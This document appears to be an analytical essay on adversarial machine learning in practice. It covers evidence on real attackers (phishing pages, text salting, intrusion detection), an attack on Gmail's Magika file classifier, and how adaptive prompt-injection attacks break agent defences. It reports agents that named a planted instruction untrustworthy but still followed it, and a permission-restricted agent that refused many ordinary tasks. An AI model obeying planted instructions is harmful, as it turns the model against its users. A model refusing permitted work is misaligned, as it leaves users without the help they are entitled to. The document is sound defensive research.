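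They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave inconclusive results for some 9,000 pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been common knowledge for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 100 such pages, 23 had a blurry logo and 20 used cropping. It adds that nobody can verify the attackers' strategy. A blurry logo, for example, may be deliberate or just a bad copy.

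*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) includes a real phishing page whose maker put the word "facebook" in capitals and changed the font. Anyone can make these changes with an image editor, which is general-purpose software.

Email attackers use equally old methods. In 2026, researchers at the security company Barracuda identified over a million phishing emails that used hidden harmless text to get past both traditional and AI-based filters, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). Suppose a simple filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any email that scores above zero. If an email scores +5 and each ordinary word lowers the score by 0.1, then 50 hidden words get it through. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, only that ordinary words look harmless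 to the filter. Researchers did much the same to spam filters in 2004, but attackers now use language models to run these campaigns on a larger scale. A million emails could come from a handful of campaigns, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how many attackers work this way.

Some attacks on models require no extra software, only an account. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users taught it to post racist messages by talking to it.

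Skilled people don't necessarily use research methods either. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Researchers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, but a criminal may care more about time. A contest is only a rough guide to how criminals behave, and submission dates don't measure how many hours a team worked.

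### How much the absence of evidence shows

Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their caution is justified, because their sources would miss many such attacks. An incident gets into a public database only if someone notices and reports it, and a seller whose altered photograph passes a marketplace's filter has no reason to tell anyone.

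The phishing data could lack the most successful attacks, because experts looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker's page that the detector confidently accepted as safe would not have reached them.

The sample was also small, at 100 pages. If 3% of the uncertain pages came from gradient attacks and experts would recognise every one, a random sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. Finding none would therefore not rule out a rate of nearly 3%, or up to 270 of the 9,000 pages. In practice, the experts might not recognise such a page, since the finished image isn't labelled with how it was made.

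PromptRiskDB, an unofficial catalogue that appears to reproduce text from MITRE's ATLAS, lists a December 2022 incident in which "adversarial examples" turned up in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. Even a blurred logo counts as an adversarial example if someone blurred it to fool the model, so the incident does not necessarily contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, and it may overlap with the pages they studied. The same catalogue includes LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write its commands. A simple count of AI incidents would therefore mix attacks on models with attacks that use them.

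The positive evidence is stronger than the negative. Crude tricks got past a commercial detector, or at least confused it, so phishers had little reason to learn anything harder. But these tricks may also reduce the number of people they fool. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people a mix of real and phishing web pages. Participants spotted altered phishing pages collected from the web more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also altered pages themselves in four ways. Pages with added typing errors were easier to spot than ordinary phishing, but the other three alterations, such as adding a background image, fooled people about as well. Participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so all these pages would probably deceive more people in daily life. Still, a phisher who could evade the detector without making the page look odd would presumably earn more, so phishers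 have a motive to adopt subtler methods if these become easy to use.

### Intrusion detection

In computer networks, the reason to doubt that real attackers use gradient attacks is that these attacks are hard to carry out. A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts staff to suspicious connections. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give several reasons why outsiders would struggle to fool such a system.

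The model's inputs are summaries of the traffic, such as the length of the longest packet or the average gap between packets. An attacker can only alter the packets, and usually doesn't know which summaries the model uses. The summaries also depend on one another, so an attacker can't, for example, make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Some summaries describe replies from the computer under attack, which the attacker doesn't control. The altered traffic must still carry out the attack, and researchers have published many attacks without testing whether it does. Alerts go to the staff, so an attacker can't easily see whether a change has helped.

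elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker with enough access to query the system wouldn't need gradients, because trial and error would do. This proves less than it seems to. An attacker who automated trial and error would be running a random search, which computes no gradients but comes straight from the research literature. "Real attackers don't compute gradients" could be true even if many of them used optimisers.

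The two researchers think attackers might succeed by changing the traffic blindly, by relying on indirect signs of how the system responded, or by training a surrogate model using up-to-date knowledge of the target's training data. Their experiments also suggest that regularly retraining the detector makes gradient attacks less effective.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same researchers repeat that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection in the real world. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search for incidents. For their experiments, they generated attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public attack library, and tested about 2,200 configurations of their own detectors.

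### Access and cost in practice

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) used an anonymous 43-question survey to ask 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access in their AI systems. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners, and didn't require a background in security.

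The conditions for all six kinds of attack in the survey, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing, existed in practice. But Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Poisoning studies assume the attacker can alter too large a share of the training data, and studies of black-box evasion and model stealing assume the attacker can make too many queries. Companies tended either to let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or to give them no access at all.

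Respondents' data also often had fewer features (the numbers a model takes as input) than the datasets used in security research. With fewer features, aimed changes have less of an advantage over random ones. In a linear model with 25 features, the advantage is only about 5-fold, so guessing is more sensible.

The survey measures opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. The respondents were volunteers, and Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be larger than the public access they asked about. Some attacks need very few queries or little poisoned data, so limited access doesn't make a system safe.

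Raff and colleagues ask whether defending against such attacks is worth the price. A model trained to resist attacks is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the normal model succeeds and all errors cost the same, the robust model is the better choice only when:

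z < p × A

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using instead, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. That doesn't count the cost of training, which can be over 100 times higher for the robust model. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, almost any loss of accuracy is too much.

This helps explain why companies neglect these attacks, but the result depends heavily on the assumed costs. Raff and colleagues point out that a loan approved in error may be repaid, while a fraudster may move the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error and p is still 1%, the same reasoning would justify losing up to 48 points of accuracy. A company therefore needs to know how often people attack its model and how much they take, but few have measured either.

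### Gmail's file classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a gradient attack was the easier option. Scanning every email attachment for every kind of malware would be slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type and sends it to a suitable scanner. One of the programs that identifies file types is Magika, a neural network that Google had released to the public. Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could have white-box access to part of its security system.

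Getting malware sent to the wrong scanner takes much less work than hiding what it does from a specialised one. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever the file's size. The researchers, all then at Google or Google DeepMind, rebuilt it in JAX, a general-purpose framework for numerical computing, and adapted a published gradient-based attack on language models. They changed only bytes that didn't affect how the file worked. Changing 13 bytes, under 1% of what Magika reads, fooled it 90% of the time across seven common file types, and changing more fooled it every time.

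These rates are for fooling Magika, not for getting malware through Gmail as a whole. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the full system by sending a malicious PDF to their own account, with Gmail's permission. They had to change the file further to get past other checks, and these changes made it less likely to open normally on some computers. They also started with a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect.

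Google then stopped using the public parameters. Retraining the model privately would not have been enough, because an attack made on one retrained copy and limited to 10 bytes still fooled another copy 35% of the time, and attackers could raise that rate by training several surrogates. So the researchers added a step that scrambles the input with a secret key, and trained the private model on scrambled files. Even an attacker who trained 512 surrogates and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. Google put this defence into Gmail. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still get past it with the private parameters or a very large number of queries, and that a real attacker might change more than 50 bytes.

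Nobody has reported criminals using this attack, but it shows that simple tricks don't always take the least effort, particularly when a company publishes the exact model it relies on.

### What this means for restrictions

Taken at face value, the record weakens the case for restricting attack code. The attack library CleverHans has been public since 2016, and researchers who looked for criminals using gradient-based attacks didn't find any. Withholding a new script wouldn't have stopped anyone from blurring a logo or hiding text in an email. A security team that watched only for the libraries in MITRE's catalogue would also have missed these attacks.

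Supporters of restriction can reply that they worry most about new code tuned to systems in use, and the Gmail attack fits that description. The researchers told Google and helped it deploy a defence before publishing, which is the kind of delay these supporters recommend. The researchers argue that releasing Magika's parameters also helps, because outsiders can study a real system and improve its defences. Their own work is weak evidence for this, since they worked at Google and could probably have studied the model without the release.

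Rules on conduct work well because phishing is a crime whether the phisher uses an optimiser or an image editor. Access controls are less consistently effective. Private parameters made the Gmail attack harder, especially with a secret key, but query limits do little against someone who blurs a logo once and sends the page to thousands of people.

The attackers described so far mostly had to write their own tools. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that engineering a tool to produce varied attacks with no recognisable signature takes more resources than the optimisation. Coding agents are built to do that sort of engineering.

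Suppose a phisher makes 1,000 pages a month and earns $1 from each one that gets past a detector. Blurring the logos takes an hour and gets 200 pages through, which leaves $185 if the phisher's time is worth $15 an hour. An optimised attack would get 600 pages through but takes 40 hours to build, so the phisher would make nothing in the first month. A phisher who needs quick returns will keep blurring logos. If an AI agent reduces the work to two hours, the optimised attack leaves $570, ignoring the agent's price. The phisher should switch as soon as the work falls below about 28 hours. Past behaviour would not predict the switch, because blurring logos is the better choice until then.

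However, agents also make simple methods easier to use. In the 2026 phishing emails, attackers used language models to spread an old trick more widely. Coding agents could also help spread simple methods for some time, especially where detectors still miss them. Agents have succeeded in developing attacks on language models, so they can do the harder work, but this doesn't show that criminals are asking them to do it.

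### The incident data that would help

Companies could start by saving altered inputs and, where possible, the originals. In the linear stop-sign example, an optimised attack lowers the score on all 10,000 inputs, while blind changes lower it on about 5,000, and rarely on more than 5,150. An investigator with both photographs could therefore tell the two apart, even if the attacker had used a slightly inaccurate surrogate. Comparing the photographs wouldn't show whether the attacker used gradients or random search, but the query log might, because a random search on the target would leave many near-copies in it. Real networks would need more careful tests, and Apruzzese and colleagues have called for research on this kind of forensics.

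The sample should include inputs that the model accepted confidently, not just the doubtful ones. If experts checked 3,000 randomly chosen phishing pages that had got through and found no optimised attacks, they could be 95% confident that such attacks made up less than about 0.1% of the pages getting through, provided that they could recognise them. Reports should also give the financial loss and the number of failed attempts, so that companies can estimate how often they face attacks and what each one costs.

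Knowing when attacks increased would help to decide what to restrict. If attacks using a method increased after researchers released its code, but not after they published the paper, that would be good evidence for withholding code. If optimised attacks became more common as coding agents improved, with no new code to explain the increase, controls on agents would look more useful. Police who seize a phisher's computer may be able to identify the tools directly, by recording whether it holds an attack library, a script written by an agent, or only an image editor.

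## Defending a system without knowing the attacker's tools

Evidence from a seized computer is available only after an attack. Before an attack, a defender can collect known attack tools, starting with those in MITRE's catalogue, and test the system against each one. These tests are easy to repeat, but a good score may show only that the listed tools don't work against the system. The defender can instead plan for what an attacker could do with any software, or with none.

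### A defence that beat one tool

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained some image classifiers by ordinary supervised learning and others by reinforcement learning, in which the classifier picks a label and gets a reward if it is right. They then attacked both kinds with projected gradient descent, using the CleverHans library. On small colour photographs, a supervised classifier was 90.7% accurate without an attack and 5.0% accurate under attack. A classifier with the same design trained by reinforcement learning was 88.5% accurate without an attack and 55.8% accurate under attack.

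A team that tested only with this standard attack would have thought the defence was excellent. But the two classifiers scored 15.4% and 16.7% under a stronger gradient attack from a standard set called AutoAttack, which cut the advantage from 51 percentage points to about one. Under random search, they scored 11.6% and 12.0%.

These figures need some care. Both gradient attacks used the same photographs and a limit of 7.0, but a limit can apply to different things. For projected gradient descent, it applied to the total change:

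‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ 7.0

Zou and colleagues don't state how they measured the change to each image for AutoAttack. The supervised classifier scored 15.4% under AutoAttack, supposedly the stronger attack, and 5.0% under the other, which suggests that the limits differed. With projected gradient descent limited to 8/255 on each pixel value, the classifiers scored 13.4% and 15.8%, close to their AutoAttack results. A limit of 7/255 per pixel value would therefore fit the AutoAttack scores better than a limit of 7.0 on the total change. It is safe to compare the two classifiers under the same attack, but not one classifier's scores across the two attacks.

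Another of the team's tests avoids this problem. They made adversarial examples on the supervised classifier and showed them to the one trained by reinforcement learning, whose accuracy fell to 8.3%. When they had run the same attack directly on that classifier, with the same limit on the total change, its accuracy was 55.8%. So working adversarial examples existed for nearly all the photographs, but the direct attack had failed to find them for about half.

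The cause was gradient masking. On the supervised classifier, each step of the attack pointed in nearly the same direction as the one before. On the other classifier, the gradients were about a sixth as large, and successive steps often pointed in partly opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out.

Zou and colleagues report all of this and conclude that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough. They recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combination gave 36.3% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. But on a harder set of photographs with 100 labels, the combination scored 18.0%, slightly below the 19.0% for adversarial training alone. They also acknowledge that an attack designed for their classifiers might expose further weaknesses.

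### General methods against twelve defences

Defences for language models have failed in much the same way. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence instead of running a fixed set of attacks. Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best to make better proposals. In some attacks, gradients guided the proposals. In others, a language model made them, either learning from the scores by reinforcement learning or rewriting the best inputs so far, as in an evolutionary search. People also carried out the loop by hand.

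| How the defence works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, over 95%; Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Trains the model on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; Meta-SecAlign, 96% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90% each; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hides a test from the attacker | Data Sentinel, every case; MELON, 95% |

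The tests differed between defences, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. They do show how little the original tests had revealed. Against a fixed set of attacks, Meta-SecAlign had an attack success rate of 2%, and the two prompt defences against prompt injection had rates as low as 1%.

Keeping the MELON defence secret stopped about one in five attacks that would otherwise have worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

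More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario tested. Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches on a subset of scenarios, where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. The 100% is the success rate of the whole group. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of beating a defence, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence about a typical attacker, but a system open to the public does face the whole group. Many of these people needed only a keyboard, so testing against known attack software would not have covered their attacks.

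The automated search had ample computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a company could hide. The rates show that someone can break these defences, but not how many resources that would take.

### The gap between fixed and adaptive tests

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Fixed attacks used ready-made templates, while the planted text in adaptive attacks was revised based on how the defended agent behaved. For each defence, the team recorded the success rate of the most successful attack of each type. On one small open-weight model, the average rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

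The team tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. It chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them, which could have made the adaptive attacks look stronger than they were.

The results without a defence suggest that the choice of cases isn't the whole explanation. Against the undefended model, fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks 32.1%. With PIGuard, a detector that screens incoming text, the rates were 3.3% and 33.8%. PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks by about 90% but did not measurably reduce that of adaptive attacks.

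Training on the output of one attack tool had a similar weakness. He et al. added examples from an automated attack to a model's training data, but most of the examples were variations on two templates. After training, the average success rate of unfamiliar kinds of attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one of those kinds rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The team's own defence trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request, rather than whether text looks like an attack. An attacker can reword planted text endlessly but can't change the user's request. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate on the first model was 2.9%, and the best attack succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases. In some of the defence's failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but still carried it out. The designers ran these tests themselves, so the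 defence still needs to be tested against outside attacks like those that broke the other twelve.

### Threat models by capability

A defender can define a threat model by the attacker's capabilities instead of by a list of tools. A threat model by He and colleagues does this for an agent that reads outside data. The attacker can put any text into that data and knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, but can't change the user's request, the model's parameters or the software that runs the agent. This threat model applies however the attacker writes the text.

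The following is a capability threat model for a filter that scans email attachments for malware. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the threat model | Email malware filter |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver a malicious file that the recipient's computer will open and run |
| Knowledge | The filter's design and any published parameters, but not its private parameters or secret keys |
| Access | Can send files to the attacker's own accounts and see whether they arrive, but sees no scores |
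| Permitted changes | Any change to the file's contents, name, type or packaging that leaves the malware working |
| Budget | 20 accounts, 100 attachments a day from each, for 30 days; unlimited work on the attacker's own computers |

The entry on permitted changes comes from a real attack, the Gmail experiment by Nasr and colleagues. They found that Gmail's interface blocked a file with the extension ".exe" before it reached the neural network that identifies file types. A malicious PDF with its usual ".pdf" extension seemed to go directly to the PDF scanner. They got their file through by removing the extension and changing some of the contents. A tester who ran an attack library on the contents alone would have missed this attack.

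The budget allows 20 × 100 × 30 = 60,000 queries, so a test that stops after 10,000 isn't enough. The attacker can also do unlimited work on their own computers, so no defence can depend on them being unable to train a good surrogate model.

A new tool matters only if it changes an entry in the table or lets the attacker do more with the same budget. If someone publishes a search that needs 73 queries instead of 400, the filter's owner doesn't have to add the program to a list. The release changes little for this owner, because the attacker in the table could already send 60,000 queries. It would matter a great deal to an owner who had relied on a limit of 100 queries, because the new search fits within that limit.

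The threat model should also define what the filter must keep doing for honest users. He and colleagues require an agent to finish the user's task during an attack, and to work about as well as an undefended one when there is no attack. Suppose honest people send a million attachments a day through the email filter, and a stricter setting blocks 0.1% of them by mistake. The owner should decide in advance whether losing 1,000 files a day is acceptable.

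### Guarantees that hold against any tool

Testing can only show that certain attacks failed, but for some threat models a mathematical proof can show that no attack will succeed. The best-known method of doing this for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

The defender makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system returns the most common label. Suppose that this label wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. No change to the original image can then alter the system's answer if its total size, ‖δ‖₂, is less than:

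R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, so when an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. In the worst case, the boundary between two labels is flat and the attacker moves the cloud directly towards it. If 90% of the copies start on the correct side, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. A move of 0.4, or 0.8 standard deviations, leaves the centre 0.48 standard deviations away and at least 68% of the copies on the correct side. The attacker needs a move of at least 0.64 to bring the share down to 50%. The proof doesn't rely on gradients or queries, so the result is the same whether the change comes from PyTorch, a coding agent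 or a person with an image editor.

The guarantee covers only small changes, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. A change of size 0.64, spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in a 299 × 299 colour image, alters each number by only 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sticker on a road sign might change 500 numbers by 0.5 each, which is a change of size √(500 × 0.5²), or about 11.

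More noise doesn't necessarily increase R. If σ doubles to 1 and the classifier then assigns the leading label to only 70% of copies, R falls to about 0.52, because the classifier's loss of accuracy outweighs the extra noise.

The defender also can't try every possible noisy copy, so they have to estimate p from a sample. In the linear stop-sign example, the photograph is 5 from the boundary, and the formula gives R = 5 if the defender knows p exactly. But p is then so close to 1 that no sample of practical size can confirm it. If all of 100,000 copies with σ = 0.5 get the label "stop sign", the defender can be 99.9% confident of a radius of only about 1.9. Neither radius covers the original attack, which made a total change of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6.

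The guarantee also says only that the answer won't change. If the system mislabels the original photograph, smoothing protects the wrong answer.

In 2019, Cohen and his co-authors certified correct answers for 49% of photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, against total changes of up to 0.5. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others had raised the figure to 71% by using an existing image generator to remove the noise before classification. The other 29% had no guarantee of a correct answer, even against changes this small.

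This form of smoothing doesn't suit the email filter, because adding random noise to a program's bytes would usually break the program, and the attacker in the threat model may change as many bytes as they like. A rule that blocks every executable file gives a simpler guarantee, as long as the filter recognises those files the same way the recipient's computer does. The Gmail attack worked because the filter and the computer used different logic to decide a file's type.

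### Limiting what a fooled model can do

When nobody can guarantee that a model will answer correctly, a designer can assume that an attacker will sometimes fool it, and can limit the consequences. For example, an email assistant that can only read and summarise messages can't forward them to a stranger, whatever instructions they contain.

CaMeL, a design for language-model agents, applies this idea to assistants that do need to act. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action. If an attacker plants an instruction to forward the day's email, the model that reads it can't forward anything, and the plan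 doesn't include that step.

Independent checks catch some of what permissions let through. Suppose that a malware classifier and a second check each miss 10% of malicious files. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of malicious files get past both. But if both are similar neural networks, an attacker may be able to make one file that fools both, and the share that gets past could be close to 10%. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several language-model detectors combined. A better second check uses a different method, such as opening the file on an isolated machine and watching what it does.

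Human confirmation suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. If an assistant requires approval 200 times a day, its user will soon approve everything without reading. Requiring approval only before payments to new recipients, perhaps twice a week, gives the user time to check each one. The confirmation screen should take the account number and amount directly from the payment order, because an attacker could cause the model to misstate them in a summary.

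Logs let the owner find out what happened in an attack and reverse some of its effects, but they don't stop the attack. A useful log for an agent records each action and the data that led to it, and is stored where the agent can't edit it.

The marketplace can use the same approach without improving its image filter. Suppose it holds a new seller's money for two weeks, and complaints and staff checks uncover 95% of banned listings in that time. The seller's expected gain falls from $500 to $25, which is less than the $30 of supervision a coding agent needs to write the script. The drop is the same whether the seller used the agent, a published script or a blurred photograph. However, honest new sellers also have to wait for their money.

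### What these designs cost

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on tasks where an agent has to act on what it finds. A user might ask it to follow the instructions in a file, or to do one thing if a report shows a loss and another if it shows a profit. Four of the defences worked on the text of the prompt, and four restricted or checked the agent's tools and actions.

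One of those four, Progent, lets people specify which actions an agent may take. It cut the success rate to nearly zero for attacks that tried to make the agent use the wrong tool. But even without an attack, the agent's score for completing tasks fell below 0.3 out of 1, which Wang and colleagues considered unusable for complex work. The agent ran about 21% faster with Progent than with no defence, mainly because it refused so many tasks early. With Task Shield, which checks each action against the user's request, the agent took about three times as long as it did with no defence, and with MELON it took nearly twice as long.

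All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, so the scores might be better with a newer one. But much of the lost performance comes from the defences' design. If a rule stops an agent from acting on instructions in a file, even a better model can't do a task that requires following them. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 41 published defences and found only seven that could support such tasks without a person's help.

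They described CaMeL but did not test it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, while completing about as many tasks as before. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's tasks rarely make the next step depend on what the agent has just read, which favours designs that plan everything in advance.

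AgentDojo can also understate usefulness under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill that the planted text has replaced. No defence could enable the agent to complete that task, because the amount and the account number are gone.

Planning in advance also makes the system more work to set up. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the result's format by looking at it, but CaMeL has to write a program to handle the result before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested the design with several agents working together and had to add a full description of every tool's output to get reasonable results. The paper describes this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

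### What remains unprotected

The tests by Wang and colleagues also included attacks that used only actions the agent was permitted to take. For example, if a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice and an attacker has changed the account number on it, the assistant uses the payment tool as intended but pays the wrong person. None of the defences did much against these attacks, or against planted text that misled the agent about which of two conditions was true. Checking the invoice against the supplier's known account number would catch the change, but someone has to foresee the problem and maintain a list of accounts.

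None of the 41 defences in the review protects availability, the system's ability to keep working. An attacker who can't make an agent steal anything may still be able to trap it in an endless loop or run up its owner's bill. Ordinary limits on time and spending would help with both, but an attacker could then use up the allowance and shut out honest users.

Permissions also do little when a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get a harmful answer, because the chatbot doesn't need to take any further action. Its owner can screen the answers with another model, but that model can be fooled as well. Nobody can impose permissions, confirmations or logs on a person who runs their own copy of an open-weight model.

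### The use of watching for known tools

Defenders still have good reason to look for known tools, because many attackers never adapt. The phishers who blurred logos and hid text in emails were using old tricks, and people who download a script often run it unchanged. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still think detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Detectors are also easy to add to an existing system.

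Suppose that 1,000 people a month attack an assistant, 950 with ready-made attacks and 50 with attacks adapted to the defence. At the rates that He and colleagues measured for the PIGuard detector, about 316 of the 950 would succeed without the detector and about 32 with it. About 16 of the other 50 would succeed either way. The detector would cut the total from 332 to 48, a reduction well worth having if false alarms are rare. On ordinary tasks with no attack, the agent did at least as well with PIGuard as without it. When someone planted an attack, though, the agent completed the user's task 34% of the time with PIGuard and 45% without it.

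The 16 adaptive attackers who get through may do more damage than the 32 others, since people who put in that much work usually expect a larger reward. The assistant's owner therefore can't treat an 86% fall in successful attacks as an 86% fall in losses. The permissions and confirmations have to be strict enough to protect against attackers who evade the detector.

Alerts triggered by known tools can also warn the owner that someone is probing the system. An attacker who starts with a public script and adapts it only after it fails leaves a record of the first attempts, and the owner can slow or close the account before the attacker gets far. If the alerts stop, the owner should check a sample of the inputs that got through, because the attackers may have changed tools.
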